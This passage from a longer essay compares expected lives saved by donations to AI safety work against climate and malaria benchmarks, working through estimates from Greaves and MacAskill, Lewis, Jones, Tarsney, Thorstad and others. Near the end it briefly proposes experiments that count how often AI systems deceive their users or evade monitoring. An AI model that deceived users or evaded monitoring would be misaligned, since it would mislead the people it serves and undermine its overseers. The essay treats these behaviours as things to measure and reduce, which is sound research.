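The donation will almost certainly save nobody, so its expected benefit comes from a minute chance of saving everybody. If each person saved would live about another 32 years, an expected half a life saved amounts to about 16 years of life, compared with 36 years for malaria prevention on Broome's assumptions.

The next table varies the assumed effect of $1 billion by a factor of 100 in each direction. It also shows the result for 100 billion people (Nolt's implied figure for the next thousand years) and for 100 trillion (roughly the number who would live if humanity lasted another million years).

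| Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved by $6,000, people now alive | With 100 billion future people | With 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 points | 0.005 | 0.06 | 60 |
| 0.001 points | 0.48 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 points | 48 | 600 | 600,000 |

Someone who gives no weight to lives that never begin would ignore the last two columns.

### Where the 0.001 points come from

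The middle row uses an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They defend the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Their estimate for AI safety multiplies two numbers:

0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe × 1% of such catastrophes prevented by $1 billion = 0.001%

The 0.1% figure is deliberately low. Experts tend to put the risk between 1% and 10%, according to Greaves and MacAskill, and the median answer in a 2018 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that a later survey of more than 2,500 researchers gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and the other assumptions stay the same, $6,000 saves 24 lives in expectation instead of half a life.

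The 1% is the philosophers' own estimate. They write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They also stress that few people were funding the work and that the only major foundation focused on it was spending less than $30 million a year. As a field grows, each additional dollar will probably achieve less.

Greaves and MacAskill had more data on asteroids than on AI, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. By 2012, a NASA survey costing $71 million had found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill still had to assume that a very large impact had a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a warning would reduce that risk by a twentieth. On those assumptions, each dollar lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Their figure for AI is 2,000 times as high but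 is based much less on observation.

An AI catastrophe also might not kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill count any outcome at least as bad as extinction as a catastrophe, such as a dictator using AI to rule permanently. Many people might survive that, so multiplying the reduction in risk by 8 billion could overstate the number of lives saved.

The philosophers themselves multiply it by the number of future people. Their most restricted estimate is the 100 trillion in the table, which assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammalian species. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ people, because people might settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. That would make a $6,000 donation worth 60 trillion lives. Even a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total, so the result depends almost entirely on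 the probability one gives to the futures with the most people.

### Counting only people alive now

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates how much of the case for reducing existential risk remains if future people are not counted. The calculation covers every cause of human extinction, not only AI.

1. The world has 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total.
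2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, or about 0.01% a year.
3. Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by a hundredth, or about one in a million.

The first step is a simplification, since people who have reached 38 live longer on average than life expectancy at birth suggests. Lewis used ranges for the uncertain inputs. The average reduction in risk was 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 years of life. The cost per year of life saved ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

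At the mean cost per year of life saved, $6,000 would save about eight months of life. But dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives only about $3,000 per year of life, so $6,000 would save two years. The mean cost is higher because it is pulled up by simulations in which the money achieves very little and the cost per year is therefore very high. As with climate advocacy, the average benefit per dollar is the better guide, which means using the $3,000 figure.

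Lewis took the effect of spending from a 2017 paper on pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Greaves and MacAskill, who used the same paper for their estimate of pandemic risk, explain that it relied on World Bank figures for strengthening healthcare systems. Lewis's estimate therefore has some connection to real programmes, but those programmes are for preventing disease, and nothing in the estimate measures the effect of AI safety research.

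If the danger is low now and rises later, a dollar spent this year prevents less harm, and some of the people alive today will have died of other causes before the danger peaks. However, Lewis considers both the 1% risk and the assumed effect of spending somewhat conservative compared with the views of people who work on these risks.

### Government spending on several risks at once

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave future generations out of their main argument. They propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Up to $10 billion of this would go to AI safety and governance.

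Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's 10% is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. Together, the three risks come to about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of that decade's total, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

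They defend the 0.1 points with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, differing in everything we are uncertain about. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to judge but adds no evidence for it.

The rest of the calculation uses standard government methods. Here, a global catastrophe means one that kills at least 5 billion people, so lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7% a year for ten years), the benefit would be $646 billion, well above the cost, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test.

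The calculation is less informative about AI alone, because the 0.1-point reduction comes from the whole package. If AI work accounted for a tenth of the reduction, $10 billion would buy 0.01 points, and each dollar would achieve exactly as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume. If it accounted for half, each dollar would achieve five times as much.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. In Jones's baseline case, this risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part:

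remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × ½^(years of GDP spent)

The 1% is cautious compared with the survey answers. The other two numbers are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely because nobody knows the right values.

The first dollars reduce the risk the most. If American GDP is $31 trillion, each of these dollars lowers the risk by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly a hundredth of the reduction per dollar that Greaves and MacAskill estimate. A $6,000 donation would then save about 0.005 lives in expectation.

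Optimal spending in the model is nevertheless 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The average across 10 million simulations with different inputs is 8.1%, although in a third of them the optimum is zero because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little. Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Gilson, 2026). One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, while AI safety funding in 2024 was roughly $110 million to $130 million, according to the reference website Longterm Wiki.

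However, the 15.8% seems far too high even if the inputs are right. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Jones values a life at $10 million, so eliminating all of the 0.5% risk that can be removed is worth only $50,000 per person. The model apparently includes only one year's cost for ten years of spending.

With that corrected, even the first dollars spent would each return less than 50 cents in benefits in the baseline case, and Americans who counted only their own lives should spend nothing. If the risk were 5%, as many AI researchers think, the first dollars would each return more than a dollar. So the case for heavy spending depends more on the size of the risk than the published results suggest.

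### The estimates side by side

These assumptions can also be expressed as the cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In the online discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a commenter calculates that lowering existential risk by one point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. The discussion also mentions $100 billion or more as a possible price for an additional point.

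The table converts each estimate into expected lives saved among people now alive. It uses 5 billion deaths for Shulman and Thornley, 7.6 billion for Lewis and 8 billion for the others.

| Estimate | Risk covered | Cost of lowering the risk by one point | Expected lives saved by $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | All existential risks | $100 billion or more | 4.8 or fewer |
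| Greaves and MacAskill | AI | $1 trillion | 0.48 |
| Shulman and Thornley, better estimate | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $800 billion | 0.38 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $4 trillion | 0.08 |
| Lewis | All causes of extinction | $7.7 trillion | 0.06 |
| Jones, first dollars | AI | $90 trillion | 0.005 |

The highest figure is almost a thousand times the lowest. Only two rows are about AI alone, and their figures differ by a factor of about 90. Both figures are based on an assumed effect of spending rather than a measured one.

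### Simulating success, failure and backfire

All these estimates treat a donation as a small but certain reduction in risk. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a tool that also allows for projects that fail or do harm. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the tool draws 150,000 random combinations. For each one, it randomly selects whether the project lowers the risk, raises it or does nothing. The default settings gave a multibillion-dollar AI safety project a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it did have one, a 70% chance that the effect would be good.

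By default, the tool counts people only up to a thousand years from now and limits the population to what the Earth can support. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a much longer future, the average result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it took billions of simulations to settle, because a handful of simulations contain nearly all the value. Suppose the donation saves a vast future civilisation in one simulation in 100,000 and destroys it in one in 200,000. A run of 150,000 simulations might easily contain one of each, or only the disaster, although saving civilisation is twice as likely.

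A fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 uses a newer version of the model. This version assumes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall if people survive it. That assumption makes survival now very valuable, because a long future would probably follow. If the risk stayed high forever, preventing one catastrophe would gain much less time before the next one.

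The fund divides its money using 14 sets of moral and factual beliefs. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything more than a century away. Their weight keeps effects on the far future from determining every grant, but it doesn't measure how much a grant reduces extinction risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the amount by which particular projects can reduce this risk "an uncertain assumption".

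### Measuring research instead of risk

Models built for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, start from information about actual programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates how much more research is expected with a course, a university group or a stipend than without it. This difference is the benefit, measured in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of work weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic.

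| Programme | Cost | Additional research years | Research years per $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 2.0 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Online machine learning safety course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 0.03 |

These figures are easier to check than a change in the probability of extinction. An evaluator can count the participants and find out how many became researchers, but can't find out how many would have become researchers anyway. The comparison is also unfair to the Atlas Fellowship, because its aims were broader than AI safety.

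The models still depend on some judgements, such as counting a year of research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early researchers can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now, when a student might finish a doctorate, is worth about a sixth as much as one today. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once AI is more advanced would rate student programmes much higher.

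To estimate lives saved, a donor would still have to assume how much each research year lowers the risk. Under the model's estimate for stipends, $6,000 pays for two research years. If a million research years would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the donation would save about 160 people now alive. If the reduction were only 0.003 points, it would save about half a life, as in the illustrative case. Counting students and the research they produce can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

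## Whether the AI safety estimates are as credible as the climate ones

The AI safety estimates are less credible than the estimates of harm from a tonne of CO2. Researchers have measured how the planet has warmed and how death rates change with temperature, but they rely on judgment to estimate how much a dollar of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. The gap is smaller for estimates of climate advocacy, because evaluators also guess how much a donation changes the probability of a single event.

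### What one more dollar does

Carleton and colleagues had to extrapolate to hotter decades and to countries without records, but they started from data on 399 million deaths. The AI safety estimates have no comparable data behind them, because no AI catastrophe has killed everyone and nobody has compared a world that spent heavily on AI safety with one that didn't.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how much $1 million could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years.

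1. If everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could surely raise that chance by at least 1 percentage point.
2. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time.
3. $1 million pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total.
4. Two trillionths of 1 percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Tarsney compares this with a 2017 estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point. That is a reduction of 10⁻⁷ per $1 million, five million times Tarsney's figure. At Todd's rate, $6,000 would save about five lives in expectation among the 8 billion people now alive. At Tarsney's, it would save about a millionth of a life. By comparison, Bressler's two 2025 estimates of deaths per tonne differ by a factor of three, and the highest estimate of the social cost of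 carbon is about 600 times the lowest.

Defenders of the AI safety estimates can reasonably argue that Tarsney's figure is a lower bound. It gives every hour of work equal credit, although the first people to work on a neglected problem probably achieve more than the billionth, and work done now can prevent disasters that later work would come too late to stop. Tarsney agrees, and thinks raising the figure by several orders of magnitude would be justifiable. But this argument doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

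Estimates for climate advocacy depend on guesses too, but Stein and Huynh could at least interview people who had watched Congress negotiate climate bills.

### Whether safety spending could raise the risk

A donation could also make a catastrophe more likely. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably may make them more profitable, which would attract investment and speed up the development of powerful systems. Suppose a programme lowers a 5% risk by 0.05 percentage points but also makes advanced AI arrive six months earlier. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, losing half a year cancels the whole benefit.

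The default settings in Rethink Priorities' tool gave a safety project that has any effect a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing harm. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the possibility of harm reduces the expected benefit by more than half:

0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

If the bad effects are more than 2.3 times as large as the good ones, the project does harm on balance.

The climate estimates have a similar problem, since Bressler's 2021 range includes the possibility that emissions save lives on balance. But milder winters would save those lives, and researchers can measure that effect. No comparable evidence shows how often AI safety work speeds up AI development, or by how much.

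The best reply to the concern that AI safety work could speed up AI development is that donors can choose what to fund. A project that tests finished AI systems for dangerous abilities seems less likely to speed up development than one that makes the systems more useful. Uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms also doesn't make the two equally likely. Climate advocacy can backfire too, as it does in Stein and Huynh's very pessimistic scenario. Still, a donor who relies on a published average for AI safety is relying on someone's guess about whether the work helps or harms, as well as by how much.

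### Many deaths or one catastrophe

Climate change kills people in many separate heatwaves, floods and famines. At Bressler's lower 2025 rate, the lifetime emissions of ten million Americans would cause about 1.7 million deaths over nearly three centuries. If the rate is right, the actual number would probably be fairly close to that.

In these estimates, an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures to set out the possible outcomes of a $10,000 donation to AI safety.

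| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe happens whether or not the donor gives | about 0.1% |
| A catastrophe happens only if the donor doesn't give | 1 in 10 billion |
| No catastrophe happens, whether or not the donor gives | about 99.9% |

Adding more donors does little to make the result predictable. If ten million people each gave $6,000, and every dollar were equally effective, their $60 billion would lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points. That would save 4.8 million lives in expectation, but there would still be a 99.94% chance that they had saved nobody.

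The rate is an average over the next $1 billion, so applying it to a single gift assumes that the gift achieves as much per dollar as the whole sum. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate the harm from a single tonne. They can check how deaths rise with temperature, but nobody can check how much each successive $100 million reduces the risk from AI.

A defender can answer that expected value doesn't require many events, just as a tonne of CO2 can do expected harm even if it will probably trigger no flood. This is a good answer to the claim that a donation is worthless because it will almost certainly change nothing, but it doesn't make the probability any easier to check. If no catastrophe happens, people won't know whether safety spending prevented one or whether there was never much danger.

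### How much depends on future generations

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $6,000 saves about half a life among people now alive, or 6,000 lives if 100 trillion people are still to come. The larger figure depends on forecasting far beyond forecasters' demonstrated ability. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts' accuracy declined towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to test forecasting skill.

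Tarsney's epistemic challenge is that the effects of an act may become unpredictable faster than the future grows in importance. To test this, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing human extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The benefit of surviving lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant, such as a different catastrophe or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway.

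If people stay on Earth, preventing extinction does more good only if the chance of such an event is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. If they start settling other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the chance only has to be below about 1.35 in 10,000.

Tarsney thinks nobody should be certain that the future will be small. If space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a very stable civilisation another one in a thousand, preventing extinction is at least 47 times as good as public health. Almost all of that advantage comes from a future with a one-in-a-million probability. Tarsney also considers futures in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy minds. One reviewer of the paper suggested that some of these assumptions might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that such judgements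 are partly subjective.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) questions estimates of the size of the future. He argues that many calculations confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all of history, leave out other dangers, and assume that the population will stay near the maximum the Earth can support.

Thorstad's example of the first mistake is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, extinction risk could be no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who study these risks put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People today can do something about that risk,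 but they probably have very little influence over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

Other dangers matter because someone saved from an AI catastrophe may have descendants who die out in a pandemic. If the risk of extinction from all causes is *r* per century, the number of further centuries people can expect after this one is:

expected centuries = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At 20% per century, this gives four centuries, or 40 billion lives if 10 billion people live in each. The population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The table applies these corrections to a $6,000 donation, keeping Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of its effect on the risk.

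| Assumption about the future | Future lives | Expected future lives saved by $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people a century for a million years | 100 trillion | 6,000 |
| The same, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | 1 trillion | 60 |
| The same, with a 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 2.4 |
| Low birth rates and no extinction | 20 to 30 billion | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The estimates in the last two rows are close to the 1.2 lives that $6,000 would save from malaria. Thorstad's corrections have a similar effect on one estimate for preventing pandemics. They raise the cost of saving a year of life from at most $5 to at least $250 if the total risk is 20% per century.

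Donors can prevent more harm if the risk is high this century, but they save fewer future people if it stays high in later centuries.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, after this century, the risk falls to one in 100,000 per century. People could then expect another 100,000 centuries, with 10¹⁵ lives. Multiplying by 1% gives 10¹³ expected lives, so $6,000 would save an expected 600. Thorstad's corrections therefore make the larger estimates depend on how likely such a lasting fall in risk is, without refuting them. Tarsney calls the idea plausible but highly speculative, and notes that most of today's worst dangers were unimaginable a century ago.

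Defenders of the AI safety estimates can sometimes make their case without assuming a vast future. Kosonen calculates that a $10,000 gift to AI safety saves more future lives than the same gift to a malaria charity saves now if humanity can expect to last another 265 years, with 11 billion people alive at a time. But this calculation uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the effect per dollar, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's lower bound.

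A donor can also leave out future generations, and the number of lives at stake is then as well known as in any climate estimate. Climate estimates depend less on people in the far future. Ignoring deaths more than a century away halves Bressler's lower 2025 figure, whereas ignoring future generations divides the AI safety estimate of 6,000 lives by more than 12,000.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

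Some philosophers think people should disregard a one-in-17-billion chance, however much is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. Otherwise, a stranger could take your money by promising to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days. You would be almost certain the stranger was lying, but a large enough promise would outweigh any doubt.

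Monton thinks people may choose, within reason, the probability below which they ignore an outcome. His own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $6,000 gift to AI safety has a 1 in 17 billion chance of preventing extinction. That is more than 100,000 times his cut-off, so he wouldn't rule out the gift. On Tarsney's floor, the chance is 1 in 8 quadrillion, so Monton would ignore it. Whether his proposal excuses a donor from giving therefore depends on the probability that the gift prevents extinction, which nobody can measure.

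Earlier writers set much higher cut-offs for ignoring small probabilities. The eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, roughly the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. That cut-off would rule out the AI donation. It would also seem to excuse Hiller's Sunday drive, which causes one expected death per 314,000 drives at Bressler's 2021 rate. Bakshi mentions this kind of reasoning as a possible objection to Broome.

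Ignoring very small probabilities is a weak excuse for emitters, because a lifetime of emissions causes about 0.17 expected deaths, which no reasonable cut-off would exclude. Drivers also can't excuse their emissions by considering one trip at a time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates this with seatbelts. The chance of dying on any one drive is minute, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to adopt a policy of wearing a seatbelt. A donor's gifts can be added up in the same way, but giving $6,000 a year for 40 years still has only about a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe.

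If Broome is right about the weather, a drive is almost as likely to save lives as to cost them. The probability that it causes a death may then be quite large, and only the difference between the two probabilities is tiny. Monton's rule would excuse the driver only if it let people ignore tiny differences between probabilities as well as tiny probabilities.

The best argument for a cut-off in the AI case comes from Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, which argues that evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. No one knows enough about AI safety to distinguish a 1 in 17 billion chance from a 1 in 17 trillion chance. However, the 1 in 17 billion figure comes from taking a small share of the estimated effect of $1 billion, so evidence about larger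 sums could make it more precise.

Any cut-off for ignoring small risks also faces serious objections. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the results depend on how people describe the possibilities. For example, a 10% risk of catastrophe this century is far too large to ignore, but if the century is divided into hours, the risk in each hour is about 1 in 9 million, and a cut-off of 1 in a million would exclude them all. Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

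Another objection is that ignoring small probabilities leads to worse results over many decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the option with the highest expected value each time if they considered all their decisions together. This supports taking the harm from everyday emissions seriously, because people make choices that cause emissions thousands of times. It is less persuasive for AI donations, since even a lifetime of giving will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe.

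### Donors as one group

Kosonen considers whether donors should think about what they can achieve together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, that cost a little to use. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would probably have stopped it. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must consider the group's chance of success, or their rule will lead them all to disaster.

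On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a group that gives $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If each member gives $6,000, there are about 167,000 of them, and each member's share is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 167,000 = 1 in 17 billion

This is the number each donor started with, so the group perspective doesn't change the estimate for someone who maximises expected value. It matters in practice only to someone who would otherwise have ignored the 1 in 17 billion.

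A donation's expected effect changes if it influences other people. If it persuades two friends to give the same amount, its expected effect triples. Some philosophers also accept evidential decision theory, on which people should consider what their choice indicates about how similar people will choose. On this view, giving is evidence that other donors will give, so the relevant probability is higher even if the gift persuades no one. Kosonen notes that this argument holds only if the donors are similar enough for one person's choice to be good evidence about the others' choices.

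Others think people have a reason to join a worthwhile group effort even when their own contribution makes no difference. That may be a reason to donate, but it doesn't raise the expected number of lives saved. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Anyone who uses this argument to encourage donors should also apply it to emitters, who together cause a great many deaths.

The group's chance of success may not be substantial either. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is only 0.1%, no amount of spending can have more than a 0.1% chance of preventing one. If the risk is 10% and a large programme can remove half of it, the programme has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The asteroid example is more persuasive because the asteroid will almost certainly hit without intervention, and the defences will probably work if everyone acts.

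### Evidence that would make the estimates comparable

Better evidence would have to show whether spending raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. Funders could start by testing the programmes they already run. Suppose 200 equally promising students apply for research stipends and a funder chooses 100 of them at random. If 30 of those students and 10 of the others are doing safety research five years later, the stipends produced about 20 extra researchers. This comparison would replace the guess about how many students would have entered the field anyway.

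The next step is to find out whether the research makes AI systems safer. Researchers could test the same system with and without a new safety method and count how often the system deceives its users or evades monitoring. They could also record whether companies adopt the method, and whether it helps them release more powerful systems sooner. These results would provide some evidence about whether the research reduces or increases expected harm.

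Forecasts could help estimate the risk of events that no experiment can produce. Forecasters could estimate the chance of specific AI accidents over the next one, three and five years, and how each chance would change if a company adopted a particular safety measure. If they gave 100 events a 20% chance and about 20 occurred, their probabilities would deserve some trust. Testing their judgement about the safety measure would require such forecasts for many companies, because no company can both adopt the measure and go without it.

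None of this would directly measure the risk of extinction. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from small accidents to a catastrophe unlike any of them, which is much harder to justify than predicting deaths in a hotter summer from deaths in past heatwaves. But a donor could then see which parts of the estimate came from observation and how much depended on that extrapolation.
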